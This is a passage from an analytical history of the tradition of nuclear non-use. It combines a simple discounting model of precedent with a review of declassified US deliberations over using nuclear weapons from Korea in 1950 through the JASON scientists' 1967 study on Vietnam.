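Suppose that G = 60, R = 20 and L = 10. With δ = 0.9, the later losses are worth 90 today, so the total loss from using the weapon is 110. This exceeds G, and the state refrains. With δ = 0.6, the later losses are worth only 15 and the total is 35, which is less than G, so the state uses the weapon. The two cases differ only in how much the state cares about later years. With these numbers, a state refrains only if δ is at least 0.8.

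Reputation alone would not restrain either government, since R is only a third of G. The patient government refrains because of the precedent, which makes its restraint fragile. Anything that makes it care less about the future removes most of what it would lose by using nuclear weapons. A government close to defeat probably has a smaller δ, and it also has a larger G.

How long the harm lasts also matters. If the yearly loss lasted only five years, it would be worth about 37 today, even at δ = 0.9. The total loss would be about 57, and the state would use the weapon. A president who counts only his expected years in office might reason this way, as might a government that expects the tradition to recover.

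Schelling became less sure that breaking the tradition would end it for good. In 1960 he thought that the first use might remove the main inhibition, and that breaking the tradition would discredit this limit on war "for all time". By 2005 he was asking whether Nixon would have been as impressed by the long record if Truman had used the bomb in Korea, and whether the Soviet Union would have held back in Afghanistan if Nixon had used it in Vietnam. He answered that "we do not know". Another use might have repeated the horror of Hiroshima and strengthened the inhibition. Or the weapons might have proved effective, especially against an enemy that had none, and people might have credited them with saving lives on both sides.

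If a broken tradition would come back stronger, L is small, and a patient state in the model has little reason to refrain beyond the immediate damage to its reputation. The precedent argument for restraint therefore depends on the pessimistic answer, or at least on leaders' fear that it may be right. L is also fixed in the model, though the record may become more valuable as it grows longer.

A government's reason to refrain also depends on what it expects other states to do. Suppose it thinks that even if it holds back, there is a one-in-five chance each year that another state will break the tradition. Its own use then adds harm only in the years when the tradition would otherwise have survived. At δ = 0.9, the value of that harm falls from 90 to about 26, the total cost of use falls to 46, and the government uses the weapon. If the yearly chance were one in ten, the total cost would be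 about 63 and the government would narrowly decide to refrain. A government that loses confidence in other states therefore has much less reason to hold back, even if it cares about its reputation as much as before.

### Why each state bears only part of the harm

The model counts only the harm that comes back to the user, but much of the harm falls on others. Economists call something a *public good* when nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one party's enjoyment leaves no less for the others. The tradition of non-use, which Schelling called "a treasure we held in common", is largely a public good. It protects a non-nuclear state that did nothing to create it as well as a nuclear state that passed up a military advantage to preserve it. People tend to do too little to protect public goods, because each bears the full burden of their own effort and gets only a share of the benefit.

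Suppose all states together would lose 50 a year if the tradition ended, and the first user would bear a fifth of that loss. Its share is the L of 10 in the example, and at δ = 0.9 it refrains. If it bore only a twentieth, L would be 2.5. It would then lose 42.5 by using the weapon and gain 60, so it would go ahead. The other states would lose more than 400 in present value.

The share is likely to be largest for a state with troops, allies and trade in many regions, since it has something at risk in most wars, and much smaller for an isolated state with few interests abroad. Schelling thought it "obvious" that the inhibition was an advantage for the United States. He therefore argued that Washington should weigh the damage to that inhibition whenever it advertised its readiness to use nuclear weapons or its need for new ones.

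Restraint is only partly a public good, however, because the damage to reputation falls on the user alone. Other governments can add to the user's losses by threatening sanctions. In the last example, sanctions worth another 20 would raise the losses from use to 62.5, and the state would refrain. But sanctions also hurt the governments that impose them, and each would prefer the others to do it. The threat is therefore most believable from states that would suffer directly, such as the user's neighbours, or from a power large enough to bear much of the harm itself.

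The tradition also differs from a public good such as clean air, where the efforts of many can make up for the neglect of a few. A single state can break the tradition no matter how carefully the others have kept it, so a new nuclear state endangers it even if its arsenal is tiny.

A state that breaks the tradition can still affect what it loses. In 1960 Schelling advised that if the United States ever used nuclear weapons to defend Quemoy, a small island off China held by the Chinese Nationalists, it should worry less about the island than about the precedent. While fighting over Quemoy, it would also be bargaining with the other side over the role of nuclear weapons in later wars. He compared the situation to a boy pulling a knife on his teacher. Whatever they were arguing about before, the teacher now has to think mainly about how to respond to the knife.

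### Crossing the line when little is at stake

Precedent can also give a state a reason to break the tradition. Schelling saw in 1960 that some governments might regard the line between nuclear and conventional weapons as a nuisance that stopped them from acting decisively. He reasoned that a government that wanted the greatest freedom to use nuclear weapons should weaken that line in advance. It could insist in public that they were just another weapon, or train friendly troops to survive nuclear explosions by setting off real weapons in the troops' own countries. It could also dig canals and move earth with "nuclear dynamite", especially in poor countries. Such peaceful nuclear explosions later alarmed arms controllers.

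The boldest way to weaken the precedent is to use the weapon in a war where it is not needed. Schelling wrote in 1966 that if the United States had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons later, in Vietnam, Berlin or the Middle East, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea "even without a military necessity". Other governments would then have expected further use, and the next use would have caused less shock. In his 2005 lecture he warned that an official who resented the line against nuclear use, as Dulles did, might try to erode it when little was at stake so that it would not constrain him in a more serious conflict.

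The model can represent such a government by making L negative, since it gains from a world in which nuclear use is normal. Suppose it expects to gain 4 a year from that world, and that using the weapon in a minor war brings 5 but does 20 of immediate damage to its reputation. In that war alone, it would lose 15 by using the weapon. At δ = 0.9, however, the later gains are worth 36 today, so the total gain of 41 exceeds the damage and the government uses the weapon. At δ = 0.6 the later gains are worth only 6 and it refrains, so patience helps protect the tradition only if the government values it.

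Breaking the rule is also likely to do a government less harm in a minor war. The government can choose a target far from civilians, such as ships or troops on a beach, and present the strike as defence. This reduces R without reducing the later gains. A government that waits until its survival is at stake has more to gain immediately, but it must act while the world still treats nuclear use as an outrage.

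People who want to keep the line therefore have reason to oppose even harmless steps across it. If they wait for a dangerous case, a series of harmless ones may already have removed the boundary. The same reasoning supports measures that make the line clearer. Schelling knew of no stronger argument for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the United States Senate had rejected in 1999, than its symbolic effect. The treaty concerns only testing, but he thought that if nearly 200 states ratified it, any state that used a nuclear weapon would stand out as violating a common rule.

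Talk alone seems to damage the tradition of non-use less than tests or use do. Schelling thought a government could weaken the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons by what it said, but could not readily destroy it, and the distinction did survive official declarations that nuclear weapons had become conventional. He observed that a treaty can be torn up, but a tacit convention exists in people's minds, and some of those people will not cooperate in abandoning it.

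### Conventions and personal rules

The philosopher David Lewis drew on Schelling's work in *Convention* (1969). For Lewis, a convention solves a *coordination problem*, in which each party wants to do what the others do and there is more than one way to do it. Drivers, for example, don't much care whether everyone keeps to the left or the right, as long as they all use the same side. A convention requires that people expect one another to follow the pattern and prefer to follow it as long as the others do. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Precedent helps people coordinate because the solution they used last time stands out from the alternatives.

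Lewis's theory explains where the line lies better than it explains why a tempted government doesn't cross it. Enemies who want some limit on their war both gain by settling on the same one, and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons stands out, as the driving rule does. But a driver gains nothing by switching sides while everyone else follows the rule, whereas a government with a defenceless enemy may gain a great deal by using a nuclear weapon while everyone else refrains. It will prefer to refrain only if the later losses outweigh that gain, as they do in the patient case above.

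A single violation would also change expectations more in the nuclear case than in driving. Drivers see the rule kept thousands of times a day, so one motorist on the wrong side does not change what they expect of others. Wars in which a government is seriously tempted to use a nuclear weapon are rare, so a single use would be a large part of the evidence about how states behave.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie described a similar bargain within one person. Ainslie and Monterosso's *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* starts from experiments on how people and animals value delayed rewards. The experiments found that a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. The formula is V = A/(1 + kD), where A is the value without delay, D is the delay and k measures impatience. The model above uses a constant discount factor, so each year's delay removes the same proportion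 of the value.

Ainslie argues that most people would take $100 now over $200 in three years, but would not choose $100 in six years over $200 in nine. If k is 1 a year, the $200 in three years is worth only $50 today, so the person takes the $100. When both payments are six years further off, the $100 is worth about $14 and the $200 is worth $20, so the preference reverses. A constant discount factor could not produce this reversal, because the gap between the two payments is three years in both cases. On Ainslie's account, a person can sincerely plan to wait and then give in when the smaller reward is close.

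Ainslie and Monterosso explain willpower as the result of treating each choice as a test case. A man who drinks tonight has reason to predict that he will drink on other nights, so he stands to lose both one sober evening and his expectation of staying sober at all. They compare his successive states of mind to players in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by cheating but all do worse if everyone cheats. He will make the effort to stay sober tonight only if he believes that he will make it tomorrow too.

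Ainslie, in *"Eyes open" self-control*, adds that slow discounting at long delays raises the stakes of this bargain. Suppose a person faces a loss of 10 a year for thirty years, and next year's loss counts for half its value today. With a constant discount factor, the losses together count for about 10 today. On Ainslie's curve, with k = 1, they count for about 30. A person who struggles to resist immediate temptation may still care a good deal about the distant future, and a rule lets him act on that concern.

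A nuclear government resembles Ainslie's drinker in some ways. Each administration has to predict what its successors will do, and if it expects them to use nuclear weapons, its own restraint does little to preserve the record of non-use. A leader may also agree in peacetime that the record is worth protecting but feel differently when his army is losing.

*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) models people who remember their past motives imperfectly. They judge their own willpower by what they did, so a lapse becomes a precedent that weakens later restraint. Governments know even less about one another's motives than a person knows about his own past ones. Twenty years after a nuclear attack, foreign leaders would know that it had happened but much less about how desperate the attacker had been, and they might not accept its claim that the case was unique.

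A government has less reason to keep the tradition of non-use than a drinker has to keep his rule, because much of the harm from breaking the tradition falls on other countries and on the government's successors. A drinker who breaks his rule bears much of the harm himself, although he enjoys the drink now and suffers later.

Ainslie and Monterosso predict that rules of this kind can also lead to "pathologies of overcontrol", in which a person guards a rule so strictly that keeping it no longer serves the interests behind it. The unanimous refusal even to discuss underground nuclear power may have been a mild case, since those who rejected the scheme gave up whatever benefit it offered in order to avoid making an exception.

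## Did the United States hold back for these reasons between 1950 and 1958?

The precedent argument is weakest when the record of non-use is short. In 1950 the United States had gone only five years without using an atomic bomb in war, and few people thought of that record as something to protect. Over the next eight years American officials considered using the bomb against opponents that had none. They did so in Korea under two presidents, in Indochina, and in two crises over small islands off the Chinese coast.

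The government has since declassified many of its officials' discussions from these years. Officials often worried about losing allies and sometimes about their country's image. They rarely worried about setting a precedent for using nuclear weapons, and some of those who thought about precedent wanted to set one.

### Korea under Truman

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 and soon drove American and South Korean troops back to a perimeter around the port of Pusan. Schelling called this the first occasion when the United States might have used nuclear weapons again. The Inchon landing in September rescued the army without them. At the end of November Chinese troops entered the war in force, and Truman's commanders again faced possible defeat.

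American bombers could have dropped atomic bombs on troops and supplies inside Korea, or on air bases and cities in China. According to Tannenwald, commanders in the field and weapons specialists in the Pentagon were more eager for atomic attacks than the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The Chiefs thought the stockpile was too small to use in Asia when they might need it to defend Europe, and they saw few useful targets in Korea. They also feared that an atomic attack might fail to decide the battle, and that enemies elsewhere would then fear the bomb less. This last worry is a selfish reason for restraint, but it applies only when a government doubts that the attack would work.

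Diplomats worried more about the country's image. Early in November an official in the State Department's Far East bureau warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". He thought using it would harm the United States even if its military results were the same as those of conventional bombing. Paul Nitze, the department's director of policy planning, also advised against using it, in a memo that Pauly describes. Nitze thought a strike on purely military targets would kill few civilians and might help the United Nations forces. But the United States was fighting in the UN's name, and he expected the worldwide reaction to put it at a moral disadvantage. Both men were predicting the reaction, because they wrote several weeks before the public row over the bomb.

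The row began on 30 November, when Truman told reporters that the bomb was under active consideration and that field commanders would decide whether to use it. Pauly calls the statement untrue. He suggests that Truman felt he couldn't publicly rule out using the bomb because that would have weakened its deterrent effect on the Soviet Union. Truman faced the conflict between esteem and resolve, since reassuring his allies might have encouraged his enemies.

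Clement Attlee flew to Washington within days. Britain had some claim to be consulted because its scientists had helped build the wartime bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the two governments had promised not to use the bomb against third parties without each other's consent, but Britain gave up that veto in 1948. The communiqué after the talks recorded Truman's hope that he would never need the bomb and his wish to keep Attlee informed. Meanwhile, American diplomats at the UN were reporting complaints from Third World officials that the United States would use atomic weapons on Asians but not on Europeans.

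Attlee's visit probably did not prevent an atomic attack, because none was imminent. At the end of November the Joint Chiefs had advised against using atomic weapons except in the most compelling military circumstances, citing world opinion, the risk of a wider war and battlefield difficulties. But Washington learned from the visit how much trouble a few careless words about the bomb could cause, and Eisenhower's officials later hesitated even to raise the subject with allies.

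Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Dean Rusk, then assistant secretary of state for the Far East, also said afterwards that Truman never spent an instant thinking about destroying Chinese cities, which would have left Americans wearing "the mark of Cain for generations to come".

These reasons apply to a war on Chinese cities, but they don't explain why Truman didn't use a few bombs against troops or airfields. Rusk's claim about the president also deserves somewhat less weight, because Tannenwald shows that Truman and his advisers discussed the bomb on and off through the first year of the war, and that in April 1951 General Matthew Ridgway received authority to respond with an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

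Another of Rusk's stories is better evidence, because it concerns a specific military target. The air force chief, General Hoyt Vandenberg, flew over a large dam on the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, and dropped the biggest conventional bomb in the arsenal on it, which left a small scar. Vandenberg reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam, and Truman refused to use one.

Fear of Soviet intervention restrained the United States at first. But the Soviet Union had little ability to attack the United States, and American leaders believed that it would avoid a world war until it was stronger. As the Korean War went on and the Soviet Union remained cautious, American leaders felt freer to consider aggressive measures.

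In his Nobel lecture, Schelling said there may have been more than enough reasons for restraint early in the Korean War. But he did not recall much fear, in the government or among the public, that using nuclear weapons would show they were usable and lose the chance to build a tradition of non-use. His memory of these months was imperfect, since he placed Attlee's visit before the Inchon landing when it came more than two months after. Still, the reasons Truman's officials gave are consistent with his recollection.

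General K. D. Nichols, probably the Pentagon's leading promoter of nuclear weapons, did care about precedent. Late in 1952 he regretted that the United States had not used them in Korea. He argued for using them deliberately against China to show that the United States was willing to use any weapon it had. Tannenwald interprets this as an attempt to stop nuclear weapons from acquiring a special status.

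### Korea under Eisenhower

Eisenhower became president in January 1953, determined to end the Korean War, which had reached a stalemate. A shortage of bombs was no longer a reason to hold back, because the American stockpile had grown from 250 in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953. It now included smaller, tactical weapons for use on the battlefield. Eisenhower wrote in his memoirs that an offensive would have required atomic weapons to keep it from becoming too costly.

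Eisenhower raised the idea of using tactical atomic weapons in Korea three weeks after taking office, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953), where the president meets his senior advisers on foreign and military policy. At the meeting on 11 February, he said the area around Kaesong would be a good target. The two sides had spared about 28 square miles there for the sake of the armistice talks, and the area was now full of enemy troops. General Omar Bradley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, thought it unwise to raise the subject with the allies yet. Eisenhower suggested that allies who objected could send three or more divisions instead, but he finally ruled out any discussion of weapons with them.

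The army's doubts were practical. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* describes a meeting with the Joint Chiefs that March, at which General J. Lawton Collins, the army's chief of staff, was very sceptical. Chinese and North Korean troops had dug in along 150 miles of front, and tests the week before had shown that well dug-in men could survive very close to an atomic explosion. The American side offered much better targets, since one bomb on Pusan harbour or on a fleet landing troops could do serious damage.

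Nitze told the generals that the State Department had no fixed policy against using nuclear weapons and was asking whether the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. He worried about Soviet retaliation and trouble with allies. Like the Joint Chiefs in 1950, he feared that an ineffective attack would reduce the value of the American stockpile.

When the National Security Council met on 31 March 1953, Eisenhower admitted that Korea had few good tactical targets. He still thought using the bomb would be worthwhile if it brought a substantial victory and got his troops to the waist of the peninsula. A civilian adviser, Deane Malott, urged him to use a couple of atomic weapons. Eisenhower replied that perhaps they should, but that the effect on the allies would be very serious because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war with the Soviet Union. Dulles admitted that the United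 States could not use the bomb "in the present state of world opinion". He and the president agreed that they would have to destroy the taboo on using atomic weapons.

Two days later the National Security Council's planners completed *Analysis of Possible Courses of Action in Korea* (1953), which set out six strategies for the war and listed the advantages and disadvantages of using atomic weapons. Standing orders at the time permitted their use only to avert a military disaster, and only with the president's approval. The planners thought that atomic weapons would remove threats to the army more quickly and cheaply than conventional ones. But they warned that heavy use would reduce the stockpile and that indecisive use might weaken deterrence.

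The planners also wrote that "a precedent would be established". This worried them because the UN side's ports, airfields and landing forces made better targets than the enemy's. They feared atomic attacks on places such as Pusan and Inchon, presumably with Soviet weapons, since China had none. This is a fear of retaliation in kind, whereas Schelling's argument concerns what other states would do in later wars. The planners did not discuss that, or mention proliferation.

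Most of the political disadvantages the planners listed concerned allies and other friendly governments. These governments might think atomic attacks ineffective, unnecessary or likely to start a war with the Soviet Union, and they would object if Washington acted without consulting them. The United States might lose their support for its armistice terms just by raising the question.

Eisenhower continued to press the case in May. On 6 May he asked the National Security Council whether four North Korean airfields might serve to test the effectiveness of an atomic bomb, and Bradley doubted that they would. A week later the generals told the council that no operation outside Korea could work without atomic weapons, and that it would take a considerable number of them. Eisenhower thought that using atomic weapons inside Korea might also be cheaper than shipping conventional ammunition from the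 United States to the front.

Walter Bedell Smith, standing in for Dulles, warned on 13 May that allies might withdraw their troops from Korea if the United States extended the war to China, and that NATO would probably "fall to pieces temporarily". Eisenhower replied that the United States desperately needed its European allies as outposts of its defence. He said many Europeans would rather surrender to communism than go through a global war.

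Smith, however, thought that if the United States won quickly, many of its friends would come back and it could rebuild its alliances. So the loss of allied support, like the loss of deterrence, depended on the result of the attack. Smith expected the harm to be much less lasting than the permanent revulsion that Paul thinks would follow most uses of a nuclear weapon.

On 20 May the Joint Chiefs presented their preferred plan to the National Security Council, which would extend the war beyond Korea and require the atomic bomb. According to Tannenwald, Collins described an opening attack with mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their positions and expose them to tactical atomic weapons. Eisenhower wanted to quietly plant the idea with the allies beforehand.

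His one real worry, he said, was Soviet intervention, especially air attacks on the almost defenceless cities of Japan. Tannenwald judges that Eisenhower and Dulles appeared far more concerned about the taboo and public opinion than about Soviet retaliation. This judgment fits the February and March meetings better than this one.

The council adopted the plan as a "general guide" in case the truce talks broke down. An attack would have been possible in about a year. The State Department's *Scope of the Coverage* confirms that the council accepted contingency planning with atomic war as an option. Within weeks China and North Korea agreed to acceptable terms, and the two sides signed an armistice in July. Schelling thought it unclear whether the atomic threat had influenced China and North Korea.

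Eisenhower never decided against using the bomb in Korea. He accepted a plan that required it, but the talks succeeded and the plan wasn't needed. His hesitation shows that he took the damage to alliances seriously, but nobody can say whether this concern would have stopped him if the talks had failed.

### Dulles's campaign against the "taboo"

Dulles wanted to remove the inhibition against using nuclear weapons. At the February meeting on Korea, he complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and called the distinction false. He repeated the argument through the year. On 30 October 1953 the administration completed NSC 162/2, a basic statement of security policy providing that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions".

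Read literally, the sentence abolished the distinction. But the State and Defense Departments soon disagreed about its meaning, and each sent Eisenhower a memorandum. *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (Smith, 1953) explained that the State Department saw the sentence mainly as permission for the armed forces to plan on the assumption that they would have the weapons. The department also agreed that the military, rather than the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, should hold most of them.

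Smith denied that the government had already decided to use nuclear weapons in any war that broke out. In a limited war, he argued, the president would have to consider whether using them would widen the fighting, lose the support of allies, or make enemy atomic attacks on the United States and its friends more likely. The president should therefore decide each case on its facts. Smith accepted that the decision to use them would be virtually automatic in some cases, such as an atomic Pearl Harbor. Under his memorandum, the president would weigh nearly the same considerations as in Korea, even though the policy paper had declared the weapons ordinary.

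Washington also tried to persuade its allies. That December Dulles reported to the National Security Council on how the British and French had responded to American suggestions for "normalizing the use of atomic weapons" at a conference in Bermuda. The following spring American representatives told a closed NATO meeting that everyone must now treat the weapons as conventional. The consequences that concerned Eisenhower depended on what other governments and peoples believed, which Washington could not change by decree as it could its own war plans.

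Dulles had to consider those beliefs himself. In April 1957 the armed forces wanted to send 280 mm guns and 762 mm rockets to Korea, and some of the new weapons being discussed could fire either conventional or nuclear warheads. Dulles told the National Security Council he had reluctantly concluded that the political disadvantages of sending these two weapons outweighed the military advantages. The decision was only about where to station weapons, but it showed that Dulles still could not treat nuclear weapons as ordinary after trying for four years to make them so.

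Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that a worldwide anti-nuclear movement, the UN and non-nuclear states did much to create the taboo, against open resistance from the American government. This counts against Paul's suggestion that the great powers partly invented the tradition to make their nuclear monopoly look legitimate, because the United States, the strongest nuclear power, spent much of the 1950s trying to get rid of the inhibition. Any benefit it later gained from non-use came from a practice its Secretary of State had opposed.

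### Dien Bien Phu

In the spring of 1954, Vietnamese communist forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in northern Vietnam. American officials discussed rescuing it from the air, and one option was to use three small atomic bombs.

The declassified record is less helpful here, because the government was debating whether to intervene at all. Congressional leaders would not support intervention unless allies took part, and Britain refused. The United States did not intervene, so it never made a separate decision about the bomb, and the garrison surrendered in May. The lack of allied support was decisive, but it would have stopped a conventional air raid too. The target was also difficult, because the besiegers were close to the French soldiers the bombs would have been meant to save.

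In this case, precedent seems to have been a reason to use the bomb. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote a history of nuclear decisions that Schelling relied on. Bundy suggests that Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, who had succeeded Bradley as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, hoped an attack there would both save the garrison and help make atomic weapons internationally acceptable. This is Bundy's interpretation, but it is consistent with Dulles's statements about the taboo.

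Army General James Gavin, who promoted tactical nuclear weapons, blamed defeat in both Korea and Dien Bien Phu on the failure to prepare for using them, which he attributed partly to moral qualms. If he was right, the inhibition restrained the United States even before leaders had to decide whether to use the weapons, because commanders lacked the trained troops and plans that would have made an attack practical.

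### The Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 and 1958

The Chinese Nationalists, who had retreated to Taiwan after losing the civil war, still held the islands of Quemoy and Matsu. Communist forces began shelling Quemoy in September 1954. American officials considered using nuclear weapons against an invasion of the islands or of Taiwan.

The government did little to hide this. In March 1955 Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use the weapons on strictly military targets, "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Bundy and Schelling both took the remark as an attempt to change opinion, not as a statement of settled policy. Schelling also thought the conspicuous shipment of nuclear artillery to Taiwan was surely a threat.

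Such a threat was risky for Dulles. If the United States sent nuclear artillery and then did not use it while China conquered Taiwan, everyone would conclude that the weapons were unusable. Schelling thought that this would have "engraved the taboo in granite". Dulles may also have seen Quemoy as an excellent chance to break the taboo. European allies might even have approved of short-range weapons fired in defence at invaders at sea or on a beach without civilians. China did not attempt an invasion, so Eisenhower never had to choose. This is Schelling's reconstruction, and it weakens the claim that allied opinion was a constant barrier to nuclear use.

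China began a second bombardment in August 1958. Pauly writes that Eisenhower at first planned to use nuclear weapons and then backed away. Pauly cites a conversation with Schelling, who thought governments seldom intend to carry out nuclear threats and gave this crisis as an example. Nitze, by then out of office, told Dean Acheson, Truman's former Secretary of State, that using nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan was an "asinine" idea. Nitze was appalled when Senator William Fulbright said he wished the president had kept to his decision, although Fulbright turned out to be only curious.

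Nitze's disgust shows what one experienced hawk thought, but he was not advising Eisenhower. Two other reasons for the restraint are at least as likely. One is that nuclear weapons were not needed, because American warships escorted supply convoys towards Quemoy and the Nationalists kept the islands supplied by conventional means. The other is deterrence. In September Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, warned Eisenhower that Moscow would treat an attack on China as an attack on the Soviet Union. Deterrence can explain the restraint of 1958 much more easily than that of 1950, when the Soviet arsenal was tiny.

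### Allies or precedent?

Allied opinion restrained the United States more than precedent did. Two presidents and their diplomats raised it repeatedly, and it influenced decisions such as Eisenhower's order not to discuss nuclear weapons with allies and his plan to prepare the allies gradually. Losing allies would also have done immediate harm, because allied troops were fighting under American command in Korea and Eisenhower relied on NATO to defend Europe.

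Officials may have worried about precedent without saying so in meetings. But when the planners listed objections in April 1953, they were trying to include every serious one, and they mentioned precedent only as a danger to their own ports and airfields.

Europeans objected to nuclear use largely because they expected Soviet bombs to fall on them, and the Soviet Union could threaten London or Tokyo before it could do much harm to Chicago. Washington could have ignored this danger if it had not needed its allies, so its restraint served its own interests in the way that Paul describes. But part of the reason it risked losing allied support was Soviet deterrence, which affected the United States indirectly through its allies' fear. In Asia, where officials worried about accusations of racism, moral condemnation probably counted for more.

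The other explanations account for some of the restraint in each crisis. The small stockpile mattered in 1950 but much less by 1953. The shortage of targets is harder to judge. Tannenwald points out that officers who favoured the bomb tended to find good targets in Korea, while those who opposed it found none. In March 1951 a Johns Hopkins University research group reported many large targets, but exercises that autumn showed how hard it was to locate massed troops in time to hit them. Tannenwald suspects that Truman's dislike of the weapons had slowed the planning that would have made such attacks possible. But Eisenhower, who had every reason to find targets, admitted that there were few, so the shortage was not just an excuse.

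Eisenhower never had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons in Korea or the Taiwan Strait, because conventional forces succeeded or the enemy chose to stop. At Dien Bien Phu, he never reached the point of deciding whether to use the bomb. Truman faced the hardest test in the winter of 1950–51, when his army was retreating from an opponent without nuclear weapons. His restraint is the best evidence from this period that self-deterrence worked, but his officials had so many reasons for restraint that nobody can tell whether the political ones alone would have been enough.

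Concern about setting a precedent could have restrained these officials only if they had expected the line between nuclear and conventional weapons to last, and several of the most senior did not. In 1956 Radford told the National Security Council that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them, and a year later Dulles accepted that tactical nuclear weapons would inevitably become conventional. If they were right, an American nuclear attack would only have hastened a change that was coming anyway, and the United States had little to gain by holding back.

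## Did later leaders hold back to protect the record, from Vietnam to the Gulf War?

Dulles had wanted to be rid of the record of non-use, but ten years later, in September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson gave it as a reason for restraint. He said that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon and that "for 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another". He added that using one after so long would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling thought Johnson was treating those nineteen years as an investment that a single use would throw away.

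Johnson was running for election against Senator Barry Goldwater, whom his campaign portrayed as reckless with nuclear weapons. So the speech is good evidence that an appeal to the record could win votes, but weaker evidence that the record influenced Johnson. Papers that officials wrote in private, while someone was proposing to use the weapons, are better evidence of what influenced leaders. The American government has released many such papers on Vietnam. Israel and the Soviet Union have released far fewer, and claims about their restraint rest mostly on later writers' inferences.

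### What the JASON scientists feared

A month after Johnson's speech, before any American combat units had landed in Vietnam, Under Secretary of State George Ball wrote a memorandum against going to war there. As quoted in The VVA Veteran, a magazine for American veterans of the war, Ball warned that firing any nuclear weapon would revive "a real but latent guilt sense in many Americans" and might bring in the Soviet Union and China. He also made an argument from precedent, that American use would give the Soviet Union a justification for using its own weapons.

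Four scientists produced a much fuller analysis. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, the physicist Freeman Dyson overheard a senior Pentagon official remark in the spring of 1966 that it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time". This appalled Dyson and three colleagues in JASON, a group of scientists who worked on Pentagon problems in the summers. In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) considered only attacks on military targets within the war zone and avoided moral and political judgements as far as they could. They spent three man-months on the work and called nearly all their conclusions tentative.

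They found little military value in nuclear weapons. American forces could already destroy the enemy units they located, but they seldom located any. In the Army's war games, a nuclear strike caused about 100 casualties on average because the players committed large forces to pitched battles within days, but real North Vietnamese troops moved in small groups under forest cover. In one exercise, a reconnaissance aircraft flew over typical army targets eight times, and its crew spotted none of them.

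Nuclear weapons would work better against bridges and airfields. They could also block forest trails by knocking down trees, but only once in any given area, and the scientists guessed that 50,000 men could reopen a substantial part of the trails in a month or two. Using nuclear weapons for the existing bombing campaign against North Vietnam's supply lines would take about 3,000 a year, and porters and bicycles would still get through.

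The scientists then asked what would happen if the other side also had nuclear weapons. China had very few, but the Soviet Union had plenty, and the scientists thought it had several motives for supplying some. It was competing with China to lead the world's revolutionary movements and would lose standing if it did nothing while the United States attacked an ally with nuclear weapons. Because they had backed down over Cuba in 1962, Soviet leaders might also fear that Washington would see inaction as weakness. Or they might want to show that the United States could not use nuclear weapons to crush revolutions unopposed.

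Moscow would presumably try to avoid a world war. A strike by Soviet submarines could destroy the American bases, but it would be an open attack on the United States. Giving small nuclear weapons to guerrillas in South Vietnam would carry the least risk of escalation. The smallest known Soviet warheads weighed around 1,000 pounds, too much for guerrillas to handle easily, but Dyson and colleagues thought the Soviet Union could make 250-pound shells for a mortar that came apart for carrying. Porters on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the guerrillas' supply route from the North, normally carried 80 to 100 pounds each, and the Vietnamese communists had managed to get heavy guns into position at Dien Bien Phu. Moving 50 to 100 nuclear weapons down the trail would take several months, but a submarine could land a few much sooner.

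American forces were excellent targets because they were concentrated in 14 main bases. These contained about 70 target areas, each one or two miles across and packed with men, aircraft, fuel or stores. If guerrillas hit all 70 in a coordinated strike with about 100 weapons of 10 kilotons, each somewhat weaker than the Hiroshima bomb, they would essentially destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam. With 150 weapons, they could strike a crippling blow even if half failed, and the Soviet Union could easily spare the material from its stockpile.

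The scientists thought a slower campaign more probable, with a helicopter park destroyed one week and a harbour the next. Explosions at three bases might kill 5,000 Americans, about a year's casualties at the rate then. They described how guerrillas might attack An Khe, a base closed to Vietnamese. The guerrillas would steal two trucks of a type common there, put a bomb in one, park it within half a mile of the helicopters and escape in the other during the five minutes before the bomb exploded.

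The United States could reduce but not remove this danger. If it split a large base into ten smaller ones with the same total area, its troops would have to guard a combined perimeter three times as long. Shelters and underground stores would cost roughly a tenth of what the United States had already invested in the bases, but building them would take time, and the enemy would see the work and conclude that Washington expected nuclear weapons to be used. A nuclear exchange in Vietnam would therefore favour the side with fewer targets.

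Dyson and colleagues extended the argument to later wars. If nuclear attacks on American bases worked, they argued, insurgents everywhere would try to get nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, having armed one friend, might see no harm in arming others in Africa or South America. Plutonium would also become easier to steal as nuclear power spread, and they estimated that India's planned reactors alone would produce enough for about 500 bombs in ten years. They therefore thought it was of "tremendous long-range importance to avoid setting a precedent" for guerrilla use. They listed the Panama Canal and Venezuela's oil pipelines, both important to the United States, among the places where such attacks could do grave damage.

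Here the scientists gave precedent as a self-interested reason for restraint. But most of their case depended on the risk of a nuclear reply in Vietnam, which is closer to deterrence than to precedent, and they admitted that fear of general war might prevent any reply. They also expected some danger from nuclear-armed guerrillas within twenty years whatever the United States did. That weakens the precedent argument, since a state loses less by breaking a restraint that others will soon break anyway.

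They gave much less space to the effect on other governments. They warned that using nuclear weapons might weaken the barriers to proliferation and to general nuclear use. Nearly every Asian government would condemn the United States, and Japan might abandon its treaty obligations. They judged the political effects "uniformly bad" and possibly catastrophic, even if the enemy never retaliated.

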